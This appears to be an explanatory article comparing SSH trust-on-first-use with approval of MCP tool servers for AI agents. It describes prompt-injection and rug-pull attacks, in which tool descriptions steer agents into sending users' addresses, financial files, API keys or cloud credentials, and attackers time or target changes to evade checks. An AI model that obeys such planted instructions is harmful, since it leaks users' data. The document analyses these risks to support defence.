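# Trust on first use as the security model behind agent tool approval

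## What approving a tool server involves

An AI agent is a language model inside an application that lets it act, for example by editing a file or querying a database. Many of those actions go through programs that other people write and maintain. A user typically approves such a program once, when adding it, and the agent relies on that approval from then on. Security engineers call this pattern, which comes from older systems, trust on first use. The standard example is SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote computers. An SSH client accepts a server's key at the first connection and checks that the key is the same at every later one. How well the pattern suits AI agents depends on what the user approves and what can change afterwards.

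An agent client is the application that runs the agent, such as a code editor, chat program or command-line assistant. A tool server is a program or remote service that offers tools to the agent. Each tool is a single function, such as looking up the weather. Most of the evidence on approval concerns servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language-model applications to outside tools and data. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits when it announced its July 2026 revision.

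The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) uses "host" for the application and "client" for a connector inside it that communicates with exactly one server. The host enforces security policy and handles the user's consent. The term "agent client" covers both host and client.

### One session in order

A session starts when a user adds a server. For a local server, the user supplies a command that starts a program on the same machine, and for a remote one, a web address. Until July 2026, the client and server then exchanged an opening handshake. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), a proposal for securing tool definitions, describes a session of that older kind. The current revision has no handshake. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), every request now carries its own protocol version and capabilities, and a client may skip the request to discover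 what the server supports. Connecting is therefore no longer a distinct event in the protocol, so developers who want a client to record its first contact with a server have to decide what counts as first contact.

The client next sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a set of tool definitions. The example in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is `get_weather`, whose definition has a one-line description and an input schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments a tool takes, in this case a city name or zip code. A definition may also include a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations, which are the server's own statements about how the tool behaves. It has no standard field for a version number or a signature. Bhatt and colleagues count this as a basic weakness, because the client cannot verify who wrote a definition or whether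 someone has altered it.

The client asks the user for approval at some point, but MCP does not specify when. A client may ask when the user adds the server, when the agent first tries to use a particular tool, or before every call.

The client also places the definitions in the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output, along with the user's request, the earlier conversation and the definitions from any other connected servers. In the sequence that Bhatt and colleagues describe, the client does this first, the model then picks a tool based on its description, and the client then asks the user to approve it. Someone who approves tools one at a time may therefore be approving text that has already influenced the model.

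Finally, the model fills in the arguments and the client sends a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments, such as `get_weather` and "New York". The server runs its code and returns a result, which the client adds to the context. The message identifies the tool by name and contains nothing that links the call to the definition the user saw.

### Why a definition is more than a label

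A tool's description can affect what an agent does, because it is part of the input the model uses to decide. In ordinary software, a function's description is documentation for programmers and doesn't change how the program runs. Legitimate servers rely on descriptions to inform the model. For example, the Model Context Protocol guidance on tools that create something temporary, such as a shopping basket, recommends stating in the description when the basket expires, so that the model can take it into account.

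A tool description can contain any text. For example, a weather tool's description could tell the agent that accurate forecasts require the user's home address, which it can find in the notes folder. An agent that complied would look up the address with a different tool and send it to the weather tool as an argument. The description's author would not need to break any encryption or exploit a bug in the client.

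Models do not follow every such sentence, but they follow enough to make this a serious problem. In a March 2026 post on annotations, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project acknowledged that language models follow instructions they find in content and cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. It also noted that a tool's risk depends on what else is in the session. For example, a tool that searches email becomes dangerous when another tool can send data out.

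This weakens a design principle of the Model Context Protocol, that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. A server's author still cannot read the conversation directly, but can write tool definitions that the model reads alongside the whole conversation, and can receive whatever the model puts into the arguments of a call. Through those definitions, the author can steer the agent, including its use of tools from other servers.

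### Three kinds of approval

Approval is the user's or administrator's decision to let an agent use a server or a tool. These decisions vary widely in scope.

Approving a server is the broadest kind of approval. Approving a local server also lets someone else's code run on the user's machine, so the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires clients that offer one-click setup to show the exact command, without truncation, and to obtain explicit approval first. At this point the user sees a command or an address, and perhaps no tool definitions. The approval can even cover tools that do not exist yet, as with a setting in GitLab's client configuration that approves "all current and future tools" from a server.

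A user can also approve a tool by name, usually by choosing an option such as "always allow" when the agent first tries to use it. The client then allows later calls to a tool with that name without asking. Under the specification, tool names need only be unique within one server, and clients should not rely on the name a server gives itself to tell servers apart. A client that stores "always allow `search`" therefore needs its own record of which server provided the tool.

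The narrowest approval covers a single call. The user sees the tool's name and the arguments the agent proposes to send, and permits only that call. *Manage approvals and permissions*, part of the documentation for Microsoft's VS Code editor, describes this one-time approval and two broader ones: a saved approval for an individual tool, and a checkbox that trusts every tool from one MCP server. Even a user who reads a single call carefully sees only what goes to the server, not what the server's code will do with it.

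Approving a single call permits only that call. Approving a server or a tool by name creates a standing permission, so the user's initial judgment also covers later calls that the user doesn't review. VS Code's security guidance advises users to save an approval only if they intend to permit matching future calls.

### What the specification requires of clients

In technical standards, MUST marks an absolute requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may set aside for good reason. Nearly all the MCP rules on human approval use SHOULD. In the revision of 28 July 2026, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny tool calls. Clients SHOULD make clear which tools are available to the model, ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, and show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server.

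The specification's overview is stricter and states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool." This sentence appears in both the November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and the July 2026 draft. However, the "must" is in lower case, and the specification treats such words as binding only when they are capitalized. The overview also acknowledges that MCP cannot enforce its principles at the protocol level. The sentence could require consent to each call, or a single approval given months earlier could satisfy it. Clients with an "always allow" option have in effect adopted the second reading.

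The rule for annotations is firmer. Clients MUST treat them as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. Four of the annotations are yes-or-no hints about a tool's behavior, such as whether it only reads data or may destroy something. Developers argued from the start about how useful annotations were. According to the Model Context Protocol post, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered during review how a client could use a flag it knew to be unreliable. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, thought clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

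That leaves open how a server becomes trusted. According to the same post, most clients in practice trust a server once the user installs it. A client may run a tool without confirmation if a trusted server has marked it read-only. In these clients, the user's first approval therefore also covers the server's claims about its own tools, which reduces the number of later confirmation prompts. A malicious operator can mark a tool read-only even if it deletes files.

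### How the list can change

The current specification allows a server to change its set of tools over time. The set may also differ between users with different access rights, but not from one connection to the next. This flexibility is useful because developers fix bugs and add functions, and a server should be able to hide tools that a user has no right to use.

A client can learn that a server's tools have changed from a notice, or by requesting the tool list again after its time limit expires. A server that has declared support for change notices SHOULD send one when its list changes, but only to clients that have opened a channel to receive it. The notice does not describe the change, so the client has to request the list again. The time limit comes with each tool list, in milliseconds, and sets how long the client may treat the list as fresh. It is five minutes in the specification's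 example. The Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) describes the limit as a hint, not a guarantee, and allows a server to change its tools before it expires.

These mechanisms keep the client's copy of the list current, but none of them requires the client to compare a new definition with the one the user approved, or to ask again when the two differ. A client can follow the caching rules and still, within minutes of an approval, give the model a description the user has never seen.

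A rug pull is a change that makes a tool harmful after the user has approved it. Willison (2025) quotes an example from Elena Cross in which the user approves a safe-looking tool on day 1, and by day 7 it has rerouted the user's API keys, the secrets programs use to log in to online services. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, a user approves a "Daily Wallpaper" tool that fetches a picture and sets it as the desktop background. Weeks later, its provider, or an attacker who has broken into the server, changes the code so that it also searches the Documents folder for files with financial keywords and uploads them. The tool keeps its name and version number, and the user sees no new approval request.

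Any remedy has to account for a difference between these two stories. In Cross's version, the tool's definition changes, so a client that kept a copy of the original could notice. In the wallpaper example, the code behind the definition changes, but the definition may stay word for word the same. If the code runs on someone else's computer, the client can't see it directly.

### Trust on first use

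Stating the older model exactly requires four terms from cryptography. A public key is one half of a linked pair. Its owner publishes it and keeps the other half, the private key, secret. Anyone who has the public key can check that the holder of the private key produced a signature. A fingerprint is a short string computed from a key, so that people can compare two keys without reading them in full. In a man-in-the-middle attack, an attacker poses to each of two parties as the other, and can then read or alter what passes between them. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name, such as a web address, and it is useful to a client that already trusts the signer.

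Under trust on first use, a client accepts an unknown party at first contact without a signer to vouch for it. The client records something about the party, usually its public key or a fingerprint, and compares that record at every later contact. A match gives the client continuity, the assurance that this is the same party as before, but doesn't establish who that party is. A mismatch means that something has changed, perhaps innocently or perhaps because an attacker is now intercepting the connection. If the attacker was already there at first contact, the record describes the attacker, and later comparisons will succeed for as long as the attacker stays.

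As with SSH, the user approves a tool server once and relies on that decision afterwards. SSH's record guards against an impostor, but a rug pull does not need one. The approved server can send a new description or run new code while keeping the same address and keys. The user had some grounds, good or poor, for accepting the server at the time, but proof that it is still the same server does not settle what that approval entitles them to expect of its later behavior.

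## What trust on first use guarantees and assumes

When Tatu Ylönen published SSH in July 1995, administrators commonly logged in to remote computers with programs such as telnet, which sent passwords across the network unencrypted. Encryption stops an eavesdropper from reading a password, but it doesn't help a user who sends the password to the wrong machine, so the client also needs a way to check that it has reached the right one. SSH usually does this through trust on first use, and how much that guarantees depends on the details of the procedure.

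### An SSH connection, step by step

The user types a server's name, and the client connects to whichever machine answers. An attacker may have diverted the connection to a different machine, as Ylönen (1996) noted in *SSH*, his paper describing the protocol. The machine sends its host key, the long-lived public key by which an SSH server proves it is the same server as before. The client then looks for the server's name in `known_hosts`, a file in the user's home directory that pairs names with keys. It also checks a second file that serves the whole computer, according to IBM's *Host key checking*.

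*Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?* (Neef and Wisiol, 2022) lists three possible results of this search: the file contains the name with the same key, no entry for the name, or the name with a different key.

When a client first contacts a host, it has no entry for that host in `known_hosts`. OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program, tells the user that it can't establish the host's authenticity, shows the key's fingerprint and asks whether to continue. The fingerprint is 43 characters of mixed letters, digits and symbols. The user can answer yes or no, or enter a fingerprint obtained elsewhere for the client to compare with the key's. SSH Tectia's *Server Authentication with Public Keys*, from the manual of a commercial SSH client, calls the first connection "very important" and advises the user to check the fingerprint with the server's administrator, preferably by telephone. If the user accepts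 the key, the client adds the host's name and key to `known_hosts`.

The server must also prove that it holds the matching private key, since anyone can copy a public key and send it. In the 1996 version, the client encrypted a random session key with the host key, so only the holder of the private key could read it. In the later protocol, the server signs data unique to the session. An attacker who forwards the real server's public key cannot produce that signature, as Ylonen and Lonvick (2006) explain in *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture*, the standard for the protocol's overall design.

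On later connections, the client repeats the lookup and the server repeats the proof. If the key matches the entry, the client proceeds to login without asking the user about the key.

If the key differs, OpenSSH warns that someone may be "doing something nasty" or that the host key may simply have changed. By default, it then refuses to connect. To connect, the user has to remove or correct the old entry, and the warning gives its line number. If the user deletes the entry, the next connection is a first contact again, with the same prompt as before.

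The `StrictHostKeyChecking` setting controls how the client handles new and changed keys. Arch Linux's *ssh_config*, a copy of the OpenSSH manual page on client settings, lists four main values for it.

| Value | Server has no entry | Server's key has changed |
|---|---|---|
| `yes` | Refuses; the user must add the key by hand | Refuses |
| `ask` (default) | Asks the user, then stores the key | Refuses |
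| `accept-new` | Stores the key without asking | Refuses |
| `no` or `off` | Stores the key without asking | Connects, with some restrictions |

The value `yes` avoids trust on first use, because someone has to supply each key beforehand. With `accept-new`, the client trusts a new key without asking anyone, but still refuses a changed key. With `no`, the client records keys but lets a connection proceed, with restrictions, when a key doesn't match the record. For example, it disables password login, which IBM describes as a defense against a false server collecting the password.

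OpenSSH also has a procedure for planned key changes. After a client has verified a server using a key it already trusts, the server can send additional keys, and the client can store them. An administrator can distribute a replacement key this way before retiring the old one, and users who connect in the meantime see no warning. Users who don't connect during that period will get the same warning that an attack would cause.

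### Why the designers allowed an unchecked first connection

Ylönen accepted the unchecked first connection for practical reasons. He wrote that SSH could not validate the key of a host it did not already know, because no public key infrastructure existed to vouch for it. Such an infrastructure consists of organizations that sign certificates and software that already trusts them. He expected SSH to use one in future. Until then, the client would normally accept and store an unknown key, since this made SSH "usable in practice in most environments". Users with stricter needs could configure it to refuse unknown keys.

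Ylonen and Lonvick described the choice more formally ten years later. A client can keep its own database of names and keys, which requires no central administration but can become burdensome to maintain. Or it can rely on a certification authority, an organization that signs certificates. The client then stores only the authority's key, but every server needs a certificate and everyone has to trust the authority.

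The SSH standard says that programs SHOULD NOT normally allow an unchecked first connection by default, but it also offers a possible strategy of accepting the host's key unchecked the first time, saving it and comparing it on later connections. It justifies this concession by ease of use, since "no improvement in security is gained if the new solutions are not used". Bortzmeyer, commenting on the standard in French, similarly argues that SSH would probably never have succeeded if it had required a certificate infrastructure.

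This argument depends on comparing SSH with telnet. Even if the user never checks the host key, SSH protects against someone who only listens to the connection, which telnet did not. The argument is weaker where users already have a safer alternative they would accept.

### The theory behind the model

In 1999, Stajano and Anderson came to a similar rule for small wireless devices with no central server to consult. *The Resurrecting Duckling* compares such a device to a newly hatched duckling, which treats the first moving thing that makes a sound as its mother. The device accepts the first party that sends it a secret key as its owner, a step they called imprinting, and obeys only that owner until the device's "death" erases the key. It can then imprint on someone else.

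The designer decides what causes a device's "death", when it forgets its owner. A hospital thermometer could forget its owner when a nurse returns it to the bowl of disinfectant. Other devices could forget after a fixed time, or only on the owner's instruction so that a thief cannot take control of them. A manufacturer could hold a master password in case the owner loses the key. SSH has no comparable rule for ending trust, and a `known_hosts` entry normally stays until someone deletes it.

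Stajano and Anderson also proposed a way to secure first contact. When a doctor takes one of ten identical thermometers from a bowl, her handheld computer must communicate with that one and not with another nearby. Radio cannot ensure this. They recommended touching the two devices together, so that an electrical contact transfers the secret and leaves no doubt about which two devices are involved. An SSH user who telephones the administrator attempts something similar at a distance, with more effort and more room for error.

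*Weak Authentication* (Arkko and Nikander, 2002) examined how to authenticate unknown parties without a trusted third party. Nikander later described it as a small study of the costs and benefits of SSH and similar methods. *Security Analysis of Leap-of-Faith Protocols* (Pham and Aura, 2011), which uses "leap of faith" as another name for trust on first use, takes from it the principle of temporal separation. By checking a stored key, a client can establish that it is talking to the same party it first contacted. A mailing-list contributor quoted by Nikander in *"Weak" enrollment models* described this as talking to "the same party, even if it is not the right party".

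Pham and Aura use the term "authenticated period" for the time during which this guarantee holds. Designers want it to last indefinitely. It ends if the client loses its record of the key. It also ends if someone else obtains the private key, because a match then no longer identifies a single owner. Ylonen and Lonvick permit several machines to share a host key, so even in normal use a match may show only that the machine belongs to the group sharing that key.

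*Opportunistic Security* (Dukhovni, 2014) proposes judging trust on first use against unprotected communication, so that any protection counts as an improvement. Designers had traditionally treated full protection as the norm and anything less as degraded. Dukhovni proposes the change because all-or-nothing systems fail to connect when something goes wrong, and operators then often switch them off.

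Dukhovni also sets limits that matter for any system that borrows the argument. An explicit security policy takes precedence over opportunistic methods, and some data is too sensitive for them. Software must not present an encrypted connection to an unverified party as equivalent to a verified one. On this view, trust on first use is a good choice where the realistic alternative is no check at all, but that is little evidence that it is good enough to protect something valuable.

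### The case for the model, with a worked example

The model's main attraction is that two parties can use it without involving a third. According to Pham and Aura, a system of certificates takes administrative effort and money, and no single authority can keep a record of everything on the Internet. Ellison argued in *Establishing Identity Without Certification Authorities* (1996) that a traditional identity certificate is neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing that a key belongs to the expected person. Shostack made the economic point in *Better Than Nothing Security* that remembering a host's key is cheap and "mostly works".

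Trust on first use restricts when an attack can succeed. An attacker who arrives after the first contact doesn't have the recorded key, so the client refuses the connection. An attacker who intercepts the first contact has to intercept every later connection too. If they miss one, the client reaches the real server, finds a key that differs from the record, and warns the user.

Suppose that an attacker intercepts each connection with probability 0.001, independently of the others, and that a user connects 1,000 times. If the client accepts any key every time, the chance of at least one successful interception is

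1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.632, or about 63%.

When the client stores the server's key, an attacker can avoid detection only by intercepting the first connection, which has a 0.1% chance of happening. The attacker still intercepts about one connection in 1,000, but the client now refuses nearly all of those. An attacker who succeeds at the first connection has only a 0.1% chance of also intercepting the second, so the user will almost certainly see a warning then. That warning comes too late to protect anything the attacker took during the first session.

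The calculation assumes that the client keeps its record and checks it every time, that the server's key stays the same, and that the user never overrides a refusal. It also assumes, as any key-based method must, that the attacker cannot obtain the server's private key.

The improvement from 63% to 0.1% depends heavily on interceptions being independent across connections. An attacker might instead have a 0.1% chance of controlling the user's network provider, intercepting all 1,000 connections if they do and none if they don't. The chance of at least one interception is then 0.1% with or without a stored key, because this attacker is present at the first connection if they are present at all. Trust on first use is therefore much more useful against someone who turns up occasionally, such as another customer on a café's wireless network, than against someone with a permanent position on the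 route. Most real attackers probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

SSH has further advantages that don't come from trust on first use itself. The client always starts the connection, so an attacker has to wait for it. Pham and Aura also point out that someone watching the network can't tell a first SSH connection from a later one. The attacker must either give up or attack every connection and risk setting off many warnings. People who travel with a laptop have usually made their first connections before they reach an unsafe network.

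Other software has lost this advantage through small design choices. When Firefox could not verify a certificate, it warned the user, and if the user chose to add an exception, it fetched the certificate again. Pham and Aura described how an attacker could let the first request through, infer from the pause that the user was deciding, and replace the certificate at the second request.

### The case against it

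Pham and Aura say that trust on first use is "unquestionably insecure" in the classical model of computer security, which assumes an attacker who controls the network at all times, including the first contact. Defenders of the method have to argue that real attackers are weaker than this, which can be false in a particular case.

An attacker must intercept every later connection to avoid detection, but this protects the user less than it may seem. Neef and Wisiol note that if the user logs in with a password, a false server can record it during the first session. The attacker can then leave and log in to the real server later. The user gets a warning at the next connection, but by then the attacker already has the password.

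First contacts can also be predictable. Pham and Aura give the example of a university, where an attacker may know when new users will appear on the network. Another example is an administrator who has lost a server's private key and tells all users to accept a new one. Many people then make a first contact with the same server within a short time, and they all expect a warning. Similarly, a user whose disk fails loses many records at once and has to make all those first contacts again.

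Trust on first use is even weaker when either side can start the connection. Pham and Aura analyzed a proposal to add it to IPsec, a protocol that protects Internet traffic below the level of individual applications. In the proposal's symmetric form, an attacker could connect to a computer, claim the name of a server that the computer had not yet contacted, and have the computer store the attacker's key under that name. The attacker would not have to intercept traffic or wait for the computer to make first contact.

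Dukhovni notes that trust on first use can make routine key changes hard to distinguish from an attack. The client can detect only that a server's key differs from the one it recorded. If it treats every mismatch as an attack, it cuts users off from honest servers whose keys have changed, but if it treats mismatches as routine, the recorded key offers no protection.

### Pins built in and pins learned

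Certificate pinning applies the same comparison to websites. A browser ordinarily accepts a site if any certification authority it trusts has signed the site's certificate, so a mistaken or dishonest authority can vouch for an impostor. A pin, which is a stored key, certificate or hash, reduces this risk. On later contacts, the browser requires a valid certificate and checks that one of the keys behind it matches the pin.

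Developers can build pins into an application before distributing it. A bank's phone app, for example, can contain the fingerprint of the bank's own key. The app can then reject an attacker's key even on the user's first connection, provided the user received a genuine copy of the app. This works well when one organization controls both the app and the server. A general browser cannot practically carry pins for every site, and changing a built-in pin usually requires a new version of the software.

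Alternatively, a browser can learn pins from the site itself. *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP* (Evans, Palmer and Sleevi, 2015) standardized a header, a line of text sent along with a page, that tells the browser to remember the site's keys for a set period. During that period, the browser rejects any connection in which no key matches a stored pin. The example in MDN's *HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP)* has a primary pin, a backup pin and a lifetime of 5,184,000 seconds, or 60 days.

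Each part of the header deals with a weakness of a plain stored key. The pins are hashes of public keys instead of whole certificates so that, as Evans explained in an early draft, an operator can obtain a new certificate for an old key without breaking the pin. The backup pin belongs to a reserve key. If the operator loses the main key, the site can switch to the reserve key, and returning visitors' browsers will accept it. The lifetime limits how long a mistake can lock visitors out, but it also means that the pin protects only visitors who return before it expires. For example, if a site's pin lasts 60 days, someone who visits every three months makes a first contact each time.

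A learned pin has one clear advantage over an SSH host key, because at the first visit the browser checks the site's certificate in the ordinary way instead of accepting the key blindly. Browser makers still withdrew support for learned pins later.

### The five assumptions

Trust on first use gives a client only continuity. A user must make five further assumptions to conclude from a matching record that it is safe to proceed. The worked example helps show how much depends on most of them.

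Trust on first use requires the user to assume that the party that answered the first connection was the intended one. In the example, the chance of an impostor at that connection was 0.1%. On a hostile network where attackers intercept one connection in ten, it is 10%, and careful comparison afterwards does not reduce it. Checking a fingerprint by telephone, touching two devices together or building a pin into an application replaces this assumption with evidence.

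**Comparison at every later contact.** A record protects only the connections for which the client checks it. Pham and Aura found in 2011 that when users accepted an unverifiable certificate in Google Chrome, the browser by default accepted it for only one session, so every session began with a new first contact. Losing the record also leads to a new first contact. If the user in the example loses it often enough to make ten first contacts in 1,000 connections, the chance that an attacker intercepts at least one first contact rises from 0.1% to about 1%. The client also has to record and compare everything that matters to the user's decision, because it cannot detect a change in something it never recorded.

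Trust on first use assumes that legitimate key changes are rare, because a mismatch is a useful warning only if honest parties seldom cause one. Oracle's *Working With known_hosts* tells users that "Host keys don't change", which is a good working rule for many servers, though administrators sometimes replace keys. In the example, an attacker causes about one mismatch in 1,000 connections. If the server's key also changes once for legitimate reasons in those 1,000 connections, about half of the warnings indicate an attack. If it changes ten times, about one warning in eleven does. If it changes ten times and the attacker intercepts only one connection in a million, about one warning in 10,000 does, and a user who dismisses every warning will nearly always be right.

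**A sound human response to a mismatch.** OpenSSH can refuse a connection, but a person decides whether to delete the old entry and try again. The client can't find out why the key changed, so the user has to ask the administrator or check another source, and act on the answer. If the user in the example overrides one refusal in ten without checking, the chance of at least one successful interception over 1,000 connections is about 10%, compared with 0.1% for a user who never does. For a user who overrides every refusal, it is 63%, the same as with no stored key, although that user has seen the warnings.

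**Same identity implies acceptable behavior.** The four assumptions above concern whether the user has reached the right party, while this one concerns what that party does, and comparing keys provides no evidence about that. If a server's owner starts copying users' files, or an intruder takes over the machine, the host key can stay the same and the client will connect without a warning. Ylonen and Lonvick state that a compromised server compromises every terminal session on it, and that "there are no mitigating factors for this". SSH users can often accept this assumption because they have other reasons to trust the server. It may belong to them or their employer, and they usually know why they are logging in.

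Stajano and Anderson treated behavior as a separate problem that needs its own evidence. The key shared at imprinting lets the doctor's computer recognize the thermometer, but it doesn't show that the thermometer is accurate. To show accuracy, they proposed that whoever calibrates the thermometer issue a signed and dated certificate, and that doctors use only instruments that have passed an inspection within, for example, the last six months.

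## How tool approval matches the model and where it departs

A client that saves an approval under a tool's name implements the first half of trust on first use by making a record at first contact. But a changed tool with the same name still matches that record, so the later comparison cannot detect the change.

### The two procedures, stage by stage

When an SSH user first connects to a server, they see a fingerprint that is meaningless by itself but that the server's administrator can confirm. Pham and Aura treat the possibility of such an outside check as a defining feature of trust on first use, even if nobody performs it. They contrast this with free email services, which give each name to whoever asks first, so no outside fact could show that a name went to the wrong person. Someone approving a tool server sees more readable material, such as a command, an address or some tool names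 with descriptions. However, there is no independent record of what a description should contain, and the server's operator, who wrote it, can rewrite it.

The comparison with SSH applies mainly to saved approvals. *Trivial Trojans* (2025), a paper on data theft through MCP servers, describes a second level of consent before each sensitive operation. A user who reviews those requests relies much less on the initial decision to trust the server.

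An SSH client finds a server's entry in `known_hosts` by name, then compares the stored key with the one the server presents. A tool approval saved by name also has an entry to find, but the entry holds only the answer "allowed", with no key to compare. Bhatt and colleagues describe clients that ask for approval the first time a user meets a tool, and that recognize the tool by its name or ID. When the server later sends a tool with the same name, the client finds the entry and proceeds. The server chooses its own tool names, so it can always produce a match. Even SSH's most permissive setting is stricter, because the client still stores the key and restricts the connection when the key changes.

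TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, gives remote tool servers some protection. According to Metere (2026) in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, a proposal for vetting servers before an agent uses them, TLS shows that the client has reached the endpoint named in the address. OAuth, a standard for granting access to accounts, shows that the user may use the server. Neither shows that the user or the user's employer has accepted the server as a provider of tools.

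On later connections, an SSH server proves its identity for the whole session, so the check covers the commands that follow, but an MCP tool call isn't tied to any particular tool list. According to tianpan.co's *The MCP Tool List Grew Mid-Session* (2026), the server can't determine which version of the list the client read, and the client can't determine which version the server is now using. Even a client that compares every list it receives can't tie a call to the definition it compared.

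An SSH client refuses to connect when a server's key differs from the one it recorded. An agent client that stores only the names of approved tools can't detect a changed tool that keeps its old name. A tool with a new name may trigger a new prompt, but there may be none if the user approved the whole server. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, points out that a server's notice of changed tools is meant to refresh the client's list, not to prompt for new consent.

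| Stage | SSH | Tool approval saved by name |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | User sees a fingerprint that an administrator can confirm | User sees a command, an address, or names and descriptions that the operator wrote |
| Record | Server's name and public key | Name of the tool or server, and the user's answer |
| Later contact | Server proves that it holds the recorded key | Client looks up the name that the server sends |
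| Mismatch | Client refuses to connect | None for a changed tool with an old name; perhaps a prompt for a new name |

Some products add the missing comparison. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification defines a "tool fingerprint" as a hash of a tool's description and schema. A hash is a short string computed from data, and in practice it changes whenever the data does. The security company Trail of Bits calls its own check of tool definitions "trust-on-first-use pinning" on its *Model Context Protocol* page. MCP itself had no such check in spring 2026. A proposal to add one was still open on 1 May, according to MCP Hangar's *Preemptive Implementation of SEP-1766 (Digest Pinning) and SEP-1763 (Interceptor Framework)* (2026).

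These checks use SSH's method but record something different. SSH records a key that identifies a party, and that party can change its behavior without changing its key. A tool fingerprint records text that any party could send, so a match shows that the text is the same as before, but not that the same operator sent it.

### An attacker who is the approved server

SSH's host key protects against an outsider. Ylonen and Lonvick describe three kinds of man-in-the-middle attack: an attacker can place a device between the client and the server before the session starts, trick users into accepting a false key, or alter packets during a session. In all three, the real server is a victim along with the user. In a rug pull, the approved tool server can itself be the attacker.

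In the SSH standard, Ylonen and Lonvick also advise against policies that let a server start sessions or run commands on the client's machine. An SSH user who logs in to a hostile server can lose whatever they send there, including a password, but much of their own computer stays out of its reach. By contrast, a local tool server already runs on the user's machine, and a remote one can write text that steers an agent with access to the user's files and accounts.

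According to *Man-in-the-middle attack in SSH*, a guide on ssh.com, most clients trust the server's key unchecked at the first connection, on the theory that an attack at any given time is unlikely. The drop from 63% to 0.1% in the earlier worked example also depended on interceptions being independent of one another.

A rug pull lacks this independence because the attacker is present at every contact, including the first, and chooses which ones to misuse. The first is a poor choice because the user is most likely to be reading then. *MCPGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting vulnerable MCP servers, describes attackers who first deploy a working, thoroughly documented service so that people integrate it and come to depend on it. In the example in *Why MCP security is different*, a tool that returns random facts works as advertised for days or weeks before its description changes.

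Suppose a company considers 1,000 tool servers, ten of them run by malicious operators. Six of the ten send a harmful definition on the first day, and the other four behave well and wait. A reviewer who catches every harmful definition rejects the six and approves 994 servers, of which four, or 0.4%, are malicious. If those six operators also learn to wait, the same reviewer approves all 1,000, and 1% are malicious, the same share as with no review. The review still has value because attackers must run a working service for a while before they gain anything. But a clean first contact is weak evidence of honesty, since a patient attacker can easily provide one.

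An SSH attacker who misses the first connection loses the opportunity, but a malicious tool operator can reach more people by waiting. If 50 people approve a tool each week and keep it, an attack after one week reaches 50 people, and an attack after twenty weeks reaches 1,000.

An SSH attacker who intercepts the first connection has to keep intercepting later ones to avoid detection, but a tool's operator can send a harmful definition for an afternoon and then restore the original. A client that stores only tool names won't detect either change, and one that compares hashes only once a day may miss both.

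The operator can also choose victims. An SSH attacker can't tell new users from old ones by watching the network, but the operator of a remote tool server that requires users to log in can see how long each account has existed. The operator could send a harmless version to new accounts and security researchers, and the harmful version to one company. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027), a study of how approved tools change, lists this kind of selective response among the attacks that its client-side check doesn't address.

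Not every rug pull is planned from the start. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, gives the example of a calculator server that passes its initial review. Six months later, someone takes over the maintainer's account and rewrites the tool's description so that the agent gives away the user's cloud credentials. In another example, the maintainer of a popular server adds usage tracking that sends thousands of API keys to the maintainer's analytics server.

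In the calculator case, the first contact was honest and the timing of the takeover had nothing to do with the user's approval. SSH's odds still don't apply, because an honest first contact doesn't keep this attacker out. Once an SSH client has stored the right key, the risk from interception is mostly settled, but the risk of a tool being taken over grows with every month the approval lasts. If a server had a 1% chance of a takeover each month, the chance over two years would be 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%. Intruders can take over SSH servers too, but SSH users usually know who maintains the machine, while a tool's user may have found the tool in a public list.

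### One tool, three events and three records

The "Daily Wallpaper" example in Bhatt and colleagues' paper shows what different records can detect. The tool asks for permission to use the internet and change the desktop background, and the user approves it. Any of three things might happen in the following weeks.

- **Rewritten definition.** The operator changes the tool's description. It now tells the agent to read any financial documents it can find and include them when it requests a picture.
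- **Changed code.** The operator leaves the definition alone but changes the program behind it, so that the tool searches the Documents folder and uploads what it finds. This is the version that Bhatt and colleagues describe.
- **New party.** The operator lets the registration of the server's web domain lapse, and an attacker buys the domain and sets up a server there. Shen and colleagues describe this as an "endpoint switch", after which every client connects to the attacker.

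When the user approves a tool, the client might record the tool's name, a hash of its definition, or the operator's public key. If it records the key, the server has to prove at each connection that it holds the matching private key, as an SSH server does.

| Record | Rewritten definition | Changed code | New party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's name | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Hash of the definition | Caught | Missed | Caught only if the definition differs |
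| Operator's key | Missed | Missed | Caught |

The tool's name doesn't reveal a change, because it is still "Daily Wallpaper" in each case. The version number doesn't help either, since the operator sets that too.

The hash changes when a definition is rewritten, even if the operator only corrected a spelling mistake. It shows that a new party controls the server only if that party is careless enough to change the definitions. The server sends its definitions to any authorized client, so an attacker who plans to buy the domain can usually copy them beforehand and serve identical text.

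Checking the operator's key detects the new party, who has the domain but not the private key. Checking an ordinary web certificate would not, because the domain's new owner can obtain a valid one, which shows only who currently controls the name. The key check does not detect the other two events because the operator who makes the change is the one the user approved. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about signed software. A signature and a pinned publisher key prove who published the code, but not what it does when it runs.

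The result for the key changes slightly if an intruder, rather than the operator, rewrites the definition. An intruder who controls the server can usually use a key stored on it, so the client notices nothing. If the operator signs definitions on a separate machine, the intruder can't sign the new text, and a client that checks signatures will reject it. This arrangement doesn't protect users against the operator.

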